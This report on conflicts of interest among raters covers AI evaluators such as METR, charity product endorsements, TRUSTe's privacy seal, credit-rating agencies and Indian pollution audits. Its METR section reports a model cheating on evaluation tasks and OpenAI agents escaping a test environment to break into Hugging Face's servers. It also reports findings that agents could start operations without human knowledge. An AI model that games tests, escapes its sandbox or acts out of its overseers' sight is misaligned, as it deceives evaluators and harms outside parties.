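The coalition's members included Microsoft and Google, which sell AI to hospitals, and the Mayo Clinic, which develops its own. In 2024 several House Republicans, including Dan Crenshaw of Texas, objected that large companies and hospital systems could end up judging smaller competitors' products. The laboratories might be too hard on other companies, whereas the worry at Common Sense Media is that a rater will be too kind to its partners.

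The coalition answered that start-ups and patient groups were members too. That October it published draft rules for certifying laboratories, which would have required the laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest with the developers of AI tools. Disclosure would help a hospital judge a laboratory's report, but it would do less about influence over the standards themselves. For example, if members agreed that every tool needed tests in ten hospitals, a large company could afford them and a start-up might not, yet no laboratory would have a conflict to disclose.

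The dispute arose before the laboratories had published enough results for anyone to compare how they treated members and outsiders. The objections were about whether the scheme appeared independent, and a testing scheme needs to appear independent before it starts testing.

### METR and the price of access

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents. It has gone further than the other evaluators in refusing the industry's money. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, has never taken funding from AI companies, and turns down donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. It does accept large amounts of free access to the companies' models. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and labels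 each evaluation to show whether the developer was involved. Of the 15 listed, 12 were partnerships. The other three, done without company involvement, covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

Donors can fund an evaluator in place of AI companies, and METR has had little trouble finding them. In August 2026 it reported commitments of around $71 million over six months. But METR still depends on the companies it studies for access, since only OpenAI, for example, can let an evaluator see an unreleased OpenAI model or the company's internal records.

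When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the published summary (METR, 2026). METR said both sides understood that the review was for confidential information, and that the review didn't change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI describes the arrangement more mildly, saying it supports assessors in publishing detailed work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review".

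The summary that OpenAI approved was unflattering. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on these tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, but more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably. METR trusted none of its estimates. It was free to report embarrassing behaviour, but its reassuring conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others relied partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI.

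METR had negotiated better terms for a larger project earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and other private information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response.

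Each company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before approving the use of its private information. The companies could remove or anonymise that information, and METR flagged a removal only if it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers would not have known if a fifth had seen its draft and withdrawn.

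METR stands by its conclusions but also describes how the relationship affected its choices. Because its work depends on good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting removals. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Careful writers drop weak claims, but METR does not say that it dropped weak claims flattering the companies as readily as weak claims criticizing them. If it didn't, the report will slightly favor the companies. Avoiding comparisons also withholds useful information from readers, since a government deciding which company to inspect first would want to know which one looked worst. Refusing industry money could not prevent any of this, because the pressure came from METR's need for access.

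### The dismissals at OpenAI

Access also depends on the employees who provide it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

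The two sides give very different reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

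Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked OpenAI to remove it once she no longer needed it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their joint letter said that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and denied that they had leaked concerns about a model to the press.

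Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company may have good grounds to dismiss someone who shares secrets carelessly, even with an approved evaluator, and the former employees have their own reputations to defend. Korbak and Wang say they were given different reasons, so the three cases may not have a single explanation.

For METR, the effect on other employees matters more than who was right. Whatever OpenAI intended, an engineer now has a reason not to mention an awkward fact to an evaluator, and METR would have no way of noticing the omission. According to Forlini, the three wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

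OpenAI has not shut evaluators out since then. On 22 October METR published a report describing weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring of AI agents, based on three weeks of work by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another research group. The report covered the system as it was in July, before the dismissals, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's staff have become more guarded. Apollo's pilot, which became public in November, will be a better test if its reports list the requests for information that OpenAI refused.

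### Raters that read only public documents

Some raters avoid these problems by asking companies for nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 AI companies on the text of their safety frameworks, the published policies on how each company will handle catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 51%.

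No company could withdraw from this exercise or delete a finding. Stelling and colleagues openly compared companies, which METR had tried not to do, and pointed out commitments that had weakened over time. They published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check any score they think is unfair. Nobody outside the companies can recheck METR's findings about the companies' internal models.

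But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect what companies do, that they scored whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company could therefore score well with a well-written policy that its managers ignore, while a careful company that writes little down would score badly.

Other raters score the gaps in what companies publish. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university research centre, gave OpenAI zero on both the instructions it gives to people who produce training data and how it pays them, because it disclosed neither. Scoring this way means secrecy hurts a company's reputation, but readers still can't tell whether those workers are paid fairly.

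A rater can also send the companies questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, did this with a survey. OpenAI replied that outside testers, including METR and Apollo, had examined its models, and that it reports their findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". The answer is useful, but OpenAI still decides which findings are relevant.

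Common Sense Media, which tests finished chatbots through ordinary accounts, falls between these groups. Neither that method nor reading a safety framework would have revealed how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers. METR could investigate because OpenAI invited it in. Raters that don't work with the labs can still examine the terms of such invitations, and lower a company's rating if its evaluators need approval to publish or if the company can withdraw from the arrangement without anyone knowing.

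## What happened when charities and nonprofit seals endorsed products?

In the 1990s and 2000s, makers of painkillers, thermometers and cleaning sprays offered charities money to use the charities' names on products. Such a deal can reduce members' and donors' trust in the charity and mislead buyers about the product. The harm to buyers matters more for a rater, because a rating exists to inform them, though press coverage usually focuses on the charity's embarrassment.

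### Ordinary painkillers with a charity's name

In the mid-1990s the Arthritis Foundation, an American health charity, lent its name to a line of painkillers from McNeil, the maker of Tylenol. In return, McNeil guaranteed the foundation about $1 million a year. The Tan Sheet's *McNeil Arthritis Foundation Pain Reliever Line* described four products, two containing acetaminophen, one aspirin and one ibuprofen. Shops already sold all of these drugs under other names.

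In the television commercial, the actress Julie Andrews said that the foundation was working to find a cure and had meanwhile "helped to create" the new pain reliever (Gram, *Tylenol Maker Settles Deceptive Ad Case*). State attorneys general objected that this falsely implied that the research was joint and that the formula was more effective than comparable drugs. They also alleged that the advertising led buyers to think part of each purchase would help find a cure. The states argued that buyers were not actually supporting the foundation, because it would get its minimum payment regardless of sales (CCBJ's *Cause Marketing* summarises the allegations).

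McNeil and the foundation settled with 19 states in 1996. McNeil agreed to pay $250,000 for arthritis research and $90,000 to each state for legal costs, nearly $2 million in all. It also agreed to refund anyone who had bought the painkillers. Both partners denied wrongdoing. McNeil had already stopped shipping the painkillers, citing poor sales.

Of the three charity deals described here, this one comes closest to showing that a charity's name misinformed buyers. The drugs were real painkillers, but someone who believed the commercial could have passed over an identical drug in different packaging. It is less clear how many people believed it. The case began with a complaint from one retired university employee in Vermont, and because it was settled, the states didn't have to prove the deception at trial.

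OpenAI was similarly vague about how much Common Sense Media had contributed when it credited the nonprofit with helping to inform its parental controls, though the nonprofit did give advice.

### The doctors and the appliance maker

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, made a bigger mistake a year later. On 12 August 1997 its executive vice president, P. John Seward, went to a hardware trade show to announce a five-year exclusive contract with the appliance maker Sunbeam, according to MPA Media's *Chainsaw vs. Sawbones*. The AMA would put its seal on nine products, including thermometers, humidifiers and blood-pressure monitors, and get a percentage of sales. It wanted the money for public health campaigns on smoking and violence, Time's *Doctors' Dilemma* reported, and the royalties might have reached millions of dollars a year.

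The AMA had not tested the products and had no plans to. A shopper who saw a doctors' seal on a blood-pressure monitor would reasonably have assumed that a doctor had checked its readings. Critics quoted in PR News' *The News Monitor* also complained that the contract shut out companies with better products. Under an exclusive deal, a competitor's monitor lacks the seal regardless of its quality, so shoppers can't judge the monitor by the seal's absence.

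About a week after the announcement, the AMA called the deal an error and apologised. It offered instead to put health leaflets in the packaging and take only enough money to cover their cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam*. Sunbeam insisted that the AMA honour the contract, and sued. CNN's *Sunbeam sues AMA* (1997) reported that the chairman of the AMA's trustees said the trustees had never reviewed or approved the agreement. The AMA fired three executives, and Seward resigned. Newton's *Doctors Vote To Ban AMA Endorsements* describes how the association's delegates voted to ban endorsements of products it does not make.

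In 1998 the AMA paid Sunbeam about $10 million to end the lawsuit, including $7.9 million in damages. The association had made an operating loss of $1.7 million the year before, according to California Healthline's *AMA: Settles Sunbeam Suit For $10 Million*. Fewer than 43% of American doctors were members by then, but membership was already declining, so the Sunbeam deal can't explain all of the decline.

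The AMA's reputation clearly suffered. There is hardly any evidence that buyers were harmed, because the AMA withdrew before the seal could have reached many shops, if any. If the deal had survived, buyers would have seen a seal that wasn't based on any test for five years.

The lawsuit also showed that leaving a partnership can be expensive, because a contract may entitle the company to damages if the nonprofit withdraws. The American Medical Association (AMA) seems to have taken this risk seriously. Its *Update on Corporate Relationships* (2024) describes a process in which senior managers review proposed uses of the AMA's name with companies and check whether each arrangement is exclusive. The executive committee of its board must also approve anything that carries a risk of large cancellation penalties. The AMA still works with outside organisations, and approved 109 projects through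 this process in 2023.

### What the attorneys general asked for

Companies paid charitable organisations in North America $535 million in 1998 to use their logos, according to California Healthline's *Product Endorsments*. The Los Angeles Times' *Cancer Society Sells Name in Exclusive Endorsements* reported that the American Cancer Society had sold exclusive endorsements to a brand of anti-smoking patch and to Florida orange juice for at least $4 million in royalties.

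In April 1999 the attorneys general of 16 states and the District of Columbia's top lawyer published a preliminary report called "What's in a Nonprofit's Name?". They argued that a charity's name and logo often falsely imply that the charity has endorsed the product and that the product is better than its competitors. Buyers often don't know that the company paid for the logo, or that the charity agreed not to work with the company's competitors.

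The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Summary of Report by Attorneys General on Charity-Business Marketing Deals* (1999) sets out six principles, the first of which is that the charity must obey consumer-protection law as well as the company. The rest are more specific:

- If the charity has not endorsed the product, the advertisement must say so clearly.
- An advertisement may suggest that the product is superior only if that is true and substantiated, and the charity itself has reached that conclusion. Otherwise it must state that the charity has not.
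- It must disclose that the company paid for the name or logo.
- It must not mislead buyers about how their purchase affects donations.
- Charities should avoid exclusive deals, and advertisements should disclose any that exist.

These guidelines were not binding, but they told charities and companies how to avoid a lawsuit. At a hearing in New York that May, many charities objected. Myrl Weinberg of the National Health Council, which represented 44 of them, said the extra wording would clutter packaging and confuse people. Charities also denied that a logo automatically implies an endorsement. Joseph Bergen of the American Lung Association said six companies had backed away from talks since the report came out, which meant less money for the association's work.

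Bill Skura, who worked for a food company, had dropped a planned deal with Save the Children. "Why should I spend money to put a negative spin on my products?" Skura asked, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities Criticize Proposals to Regulate Marketing Deals* (1999). The complaint rather helps the attorneys general. If shoppers took the logo only as a sign of support for a good cause, a line saying that the charity had not judged the product would do little damage. (Skura also blamed uncertainty about what the regulators wanted, so the wording may not have been the whole reason.)

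Arthur Weissman, president of Green Seal, a nonprofit environmental certifier that did test products, also objected. He said that charities that lend their names without evaluating products undercut the credibility of groups that do evaluate them. A rater with corporate partners can undercut its own credibility in the same way, because a parent who sees only its name may not know whether it reflects tests or a partnership.

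The American Cancer Society accepted one proposal, which was that advertisements should disclose any payment for the use of a charity's name. States kept working on the problem, and New York's attorney general published further "best practices" in 2012, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman.

### The Sierra Club and Green Works

In January 2008, nine years after this advice, Clorox, a company best known for bleach, launched its Green Works cleaners. The Sierra Club, one of America's largest environmental groups, let Clorox put the club's logo on the range in return for a fee based partly on sales. Branna (2008), in *Sierra Club Chapter is in turmoil after endorsing Clorox*, called it the first product endorsement in the club's 116-year history.

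The Sierra Club would not disclose how much it expected to earn and said it treated all donations this way, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sierra Club feeling heat over Clorox partnership*. Clorox later reported in *Green Works® Natural Cleaners and Sierra Club® Celebrate Two-Year Anniversary* (2010) that it gave the club $645,000 for 2009 and more than $1.1 million over the first two years. In a footnote to the same announcement, Clorox states that use of the club's logo is not an endorsement. The attorneys general had asked for that kind of statement, but it is odd in a document that also quotes the club's chairman, Carl Pope, praising the partnership.

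Many members were furious. The whole board of the club's northern Michigan group resigned, and several state chapters criticised the deal. New York's chapter resolved that endorsing a product for payment "severely diminishes our conservation integrity and credibility", according to *Sierra Club, Clorox Deal Sparks Feud*. In March 2008 the national board removed the leaders of the 35,000-member Florida chapter, who had been highly critical, and suspended the chapter for four years. Montague says in a hostile essay, *The Clorox debacle continues*, that the club had never done this to a state chapter before.

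It is also unclear who checked the cleaners. Farsetta reported on the watchdog site PR Watch that the club's corporate relations committee had reviewed and rejected the deal. Pope told activists that the club's toxic substances committee had vetted the products, but its chair, Jessica Frohman, said the committee had not officially signed off on them, according to *Sierra Club expels Florida chapter amid 'sell-out'*.

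The Green Works products were apparently sound. Clorox made them from plant-based ingredients, and the US Environmental Protection Agency recognised them for using safer chemistry, so someone who bought them because of the logo probably got roughly what it implied. There was a bitter row inside the Sierra Club, but little sign that the charity misled buyers about the product, which makes its case almost the reverse of the Arthritis Foundation's.

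### How good is the defence of these deals?

Supporters of such deals argue that they bring charities money, help good products reach more people and encourage companies to make better ones. The Sierra Club's case is the strongest evidence for the argument about reach. The club's spokesman, David Willett, said that existing green cleaners cost more and were harder to find, and that it wanted them to be as popular with Wal-Mart shoppers as with customers of organic co-ops. A trusted name could also reassure wary buyers. Pope, quoted by SourceWatch, argued that some people would not switch to a safer cleaner because they suspected that its green claims were a scam.

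Clorox said sales of natural cleaners more than doubled in the partnership's first two years. That fits the argument, but Clorox also had a marketing budget and shelf space that smaller makers lacked, and nobody knows how well Green Works would have sold without the logo. Green Works sales later fell, and Clorox removed the logo in 2013.

Product endorsements had mixed financial results. The Arthritis Foundation was guaranteed about $1 million a year and the Sierra Club earned about half that, but the American Medical Association lost about $10 million. The income supported the charities' other work and did not make their names a better guide to the products.

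None of the three cases shows a charity making a product better. The Arthritis Foundation's painkillers contained standard drugs, the AMA did not even plan to test Sunbeam's appliances, and there is no sign that the Sierra Club changed what went into Green Works. But these deals are weak evidence about whether a rater's advice can make products safer, because the charities mostly licensed their names and gave little or no advice.

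### A seal that less trustworthy websites bought

TRUSTe, which issued a privacy seal for websites, was closer to a rater because it promised to check the companies that displayed its seal. It began in 1996 as a nonprofit and charged websites up to $7,000 a year, according to Datamation's *How trustworthy is the TRUSTe logo*. Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, and in 1999 federal regulators favoured such schemes over a comprehensive privacy law.

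In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether websites with the seal were more trustworthy than those without it. He looked up how about half a million of the most popular websites had done in automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that websites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared the results with the membership lists of TRUSTe and a competing seal, BBBOnLine.

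| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Most websites with TRUSTe's seal were trustworthy, but websites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which occurs when one side of a deal knows something the other can't see, and those with something to hide are the most eager to take part. Insurers face it when the people who expect to make claims buy the most insurance. Similarly, a website that sends junk mail has more use for a seal than a website people already trust, so it is more likely to seek one, and it will get one if the certifier hardly checks.

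A seal is evidence that a website is trustworthy only if trustworthy websites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy websites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal should therefore have made users slightly more suspicious of a website.

Large interactive websites might both buy more seals and fail more automated tests, which would make the seal look worse than it was. Edelman checked this by comparing only websites with sign-up forms or downloads, and TRUSTe's members still did worse. He also found that the membership had become less trustworthy over time. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in 2006. Edelman had to assume that websites untrustworthy at the time of the tests had always been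 so. Later members could buy a seal that owed its good reputation to the respectable early members.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected these findings when Edelman first published them. It said that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified website had to change its policies, practices or pages first. If so, TRUSTe's checks improved some websites, whereas the three charities could not show a similar effect. TRUSTe also responded to Edelman's criticism of four members, saying that two had left the programme, one had been listed by mistake and the fourth would have to submit its software for a new certification. Removing all four from the data would lower the share of untrustworthy members only from 5.4% to 5.0%.

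TRUSTe's better objection was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. The seal covered how a website disclosed and used personal data, and had no rule against spyware or floods of email, so a website could obey TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied in effect that users take a seal as a sign of general good conduct. Both can be right, because the seal could be accurate by its own rules and still mislead the people who relied on it.

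BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly, and its members looked better than average. But only three of the 287 websites failed, so the difference could be due to chance. Among websites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the seal was negative, but not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the programme to new applicants. Strict checks are slow, and a certifier funded by fees earns nothing from the companies it rejects.

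Common Sense Media chooses which AI products to rate, so adverse selection is a smaller danger for its ratings than it was for TRUSTe's seal. Partnerships are more exposed to it, because an AI company that parents distrust has more to gain from partnering with a children's charity than a company they already trust. A partnership is therefore not evidence that a company's products are better than its competitors', though they aren't necessarily worse.

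### The government's case against TRUSTe

TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008. In November 2014 it agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, that it had deceived the public. TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified every member each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. If TRUSTe had about 1,500 members throughout, as it did in 2006, that would be roughly one check in ten.

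The agency also alleged that TRUSTe had let members keep calling it a nonprofit after it stopped being one. TRUSTe had supplied the wording for their privacy policies and did not make them update it. Users who trusted a nonprofit more than a business were therefore relying on a status TRUSTe no longer had.

TRUSTe paid $200,000 and did not admit wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said the company regretted failing to meet its own standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC (2015) announced the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. TRUSTe also ran a government-approved programme that oversaw compliance with the federal law on children's online privacy, and the order requires it to keep detailed records of that work for ten years.

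Both of the agency's allegations concerned false statements about TRUSTe and its checks. The agency did not allege that the unchecked websites had mistreated anyone's data, so Edelman's test remains the better evidence about the websites. Some of the websites that TRUSTe failed to recheck may have behaved well, but users had paid attention to a seal that was supposed to mean someone had checked.

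## What do credit ratings and audits show about raters paid by those they rate?

TRUSTe charged the websites it certified. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) similarly charge the borrowers, or issuers, whose bonds they grade, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. The grades reflect how likely the borrower is to default, with AAA for the safest bonds. Economists have studied this conflict of interest closely, partly because they can check years later which bonds defaulted.

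### When S&P began charging issuers

Moody's and S&P once charged investors for their ratings. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

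S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. The rise cut issuers' interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, saving them $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 money. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. If S&P had adopted a more generous method, its other ratings would probably have risen too.

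The comparison does not show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too strict when investors were paying. Investors can also want flattering ratings. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Under the rules, some investors can hold a risky bond cheaply only if it has a good rating, so a generous agency helps them earn more.

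The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends having issuers pay for their own ratings as less biased than the alternatives. It notes that products with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even among the mortgage products at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis. This suggests that the agencies ranked products in roughly the right order, but they could have done that even if they had rated every product one step too high. A parent who reads that a chatbot is a "Moderate" risk wants to know how dangerous it is, not only how it compares with competitors.

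### How agencies came to advise on what they rated

The closest financial match to co-development is the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool's income in layers called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after the others have lost everything. A bank can therefore turn a pool of mediocre loans into a large AAA tranche and some much riskier ones.

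A company that issues an ordinary bond can't easily redesign itself to get a better grade, but a bank can keep adjusting a CDO. The Committee on the Global Financial System's *The role of ratings in structured finance* (2005), a report by central bankers, describes how banks used the agencies' own models to design deals and then settled the details in discussion with the agencies. The committee called this implicit structuring advice. An agency that gave it was later reviewing its own work. (American rules now bar agencies from consulting on products they rate.)

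The agencies also gave banks their rating software for free, according to *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009). An AI developer can similarly use the Youth AI Safety Institute's open-source tests to find and fix real faults, or to tune a chatbot until it barely passes.

The business grew quickly, and in 2003 Moody's earned $460 million from rating CDOs and similar products, more than 40% of its ratings revenue. The committee still judged that the conflicts of interest were not materially different from those in other ratings. It worried more about what would happen if separate advisory services became a large source of income.

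In 2008, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, thought that having issuers pay for ratings might cause worse conflicts of interest for structured finance products than elsewhere, because the bank could adjust the deal to get the rating it wanted and had substantial influence over which agency to hire. SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies* also quotes the staff on "the ongoing threat of losing deals". The SEC said that none of the agencies its staff examined had comprehensive written procedures for rating these products.

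### Upward adjustments

Griffin and Tang obtained one of the three big agencies' data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. For each CDO, they compared the share that the agency's own model would have rated AAA with the share that the agency did rate AAA. The correlation was only 0.49, so something besides the model had a large influence on the ratings. To check that the model was conventional, they also built a simple simulation, and its correlation with the model was 0.82.

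The agency's adjustments were upward 84% of the time and added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. They were largest in the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, where the agency added 26.8 points to the model's AAA share of 42.6%. In the top fifth, the agency added almost nothing.

Agencies say that a committee decides each rating and may depart from the model, which can be reasonable if, for example, a CDO has an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang checked for such features and found that they did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also later downgraded more severely. If the committees had known about strengths that the model missed, those CDOs should have done no worse than the others.

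The agency had also relaxed its standard for AAA. In the version of the study published three years later, Griffin and Tang (2012) reported that before April 2007, 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. After accounting for both problems, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, three grades lower. By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings remained.

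None of this proves that analysts knowingly gave false ratings. The SEC's staff examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang describe the evidence of mishandling as a few embarrassing messages. In the best known, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Competition may have influenced the analysts more than any plan to deceive did. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that agencies raised their ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

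Outsiders could run a similar check on an AI rater if it published the rating its written criteria gave before any adjustment. A long series of adjustments that mostly favoured the rater's partners would be strong evidence of bias, though a single one would not. The Youth AI Safety Institute sets its ratings by judgement, so readers see only the final level.

### When reputation keeps a rater honest

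The agencies' usual defence is that they would ruin their reputations if they sold false ratings. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, use a mathematical model to work out when this is true. In its simplest form, the model has one rater and five steps:

1. The rater announces its fee.
2. It examines a product, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and privately reaches a conclusion that is usually right.
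3. It shows the issuer a proposed rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, so it never buys a bad one.
4. Investors see the rating, if there is one, and decide how much to buy. Some understand the rater's incentives, while others take ratings at face value.
5. If a product with a good rating defaults, investors find out whether the rater had privately thought it was bad. If so, they ignore the rater from then on.

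Suppose the rater concludes that a product is bad. It earns nothing if it says so, whereas lying earns it the fee but may lose it future business. The expected loss from lying is e × p × ρ, where e is the chance that the rater's conclusion is right, p is the chance that a bad product defaults and ρ is the value of the future business. The rater stays honest as long as the fee is smaller than this expected loss.

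For example, if the rater is right 90% of the time, a fifth of bad products default and its future business is worth $10 million, it expects to lose $1.8 million by lying about a bad product. It would therefore gain from lying for a fee of $2 million, but not for $1 million. In a boom, perhaps only 5% of bad products default, so the expected loss falls to $450,000 and a $1 million fee is enough to make lying profitable. Booms may also make investors more trusting, which makes a good rating worth more to issuers and lets the rater charge more for a lie.

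Large customers add to the temptation, because a rater that offends one of them loses many future fees. Bolton and colleagues cite an SEC sample in which 12 banks arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage deals.

Reputation does nothing to stop "ratings shopping", in which an issuer approaches several raters and publishes only the ratings it likes. If every rater is honest and right 90% of the time, a bad product has a 10% chance of getting a good rating from one rater. If the raters' errors are independent, the chance of at least one good rating rises to 19% with two raters and 27% with three. Nobody has lied, so no rater loses its reputation, but trusting investors see a good rating and don't ask about the unpublished ones.

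In the model, two honest raters serve the market worse than one honest rater, because the second gives issuers another chance to shop for a favorable rating, but two honest raters are still better than one that lies. In *Credit Rating and Competition* (2010), Camanho, Deb and Liu also found in a model that competition makes inflated ratings more likely.

Ratings shopping depends on investors not knowing which ratings an issuer has bought. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* explains that if they do know, the issuer has to publish all of them, because investors will assume the worst about any that are missing.

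In 2008 the three big rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay before the analysis began. In Bolton and colleagues' model, paying upfront removes the reason to inflate ratings, because the rater gets the same fee whatever rating it gives. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, so Bolton and colleagues would also make publication compulsory. They add that a rater that has already been paid has little reason to do careful work, so someone may need to oversee its methods.

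### An experiment with pollution audits

Few researchers have been able to change who pays a rater and measure the effect. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan did so in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where factories that could pollute heavily had to hire private auditors. The auditors measured pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

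Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants over two years. They picked about half at random for four reforms:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
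- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges checked some of those plants too, without warning the auditors.

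The old system turned out to be badly corrupted. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors reported only 7% of readings above the legal limit at these plants, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit, and the reforms reduced the clustering without ending it:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Re-checks |
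|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the reforms | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants covered by the reforms, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

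The plants under the reforms also became cleaner than the others, with pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Water pollution fell, but the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

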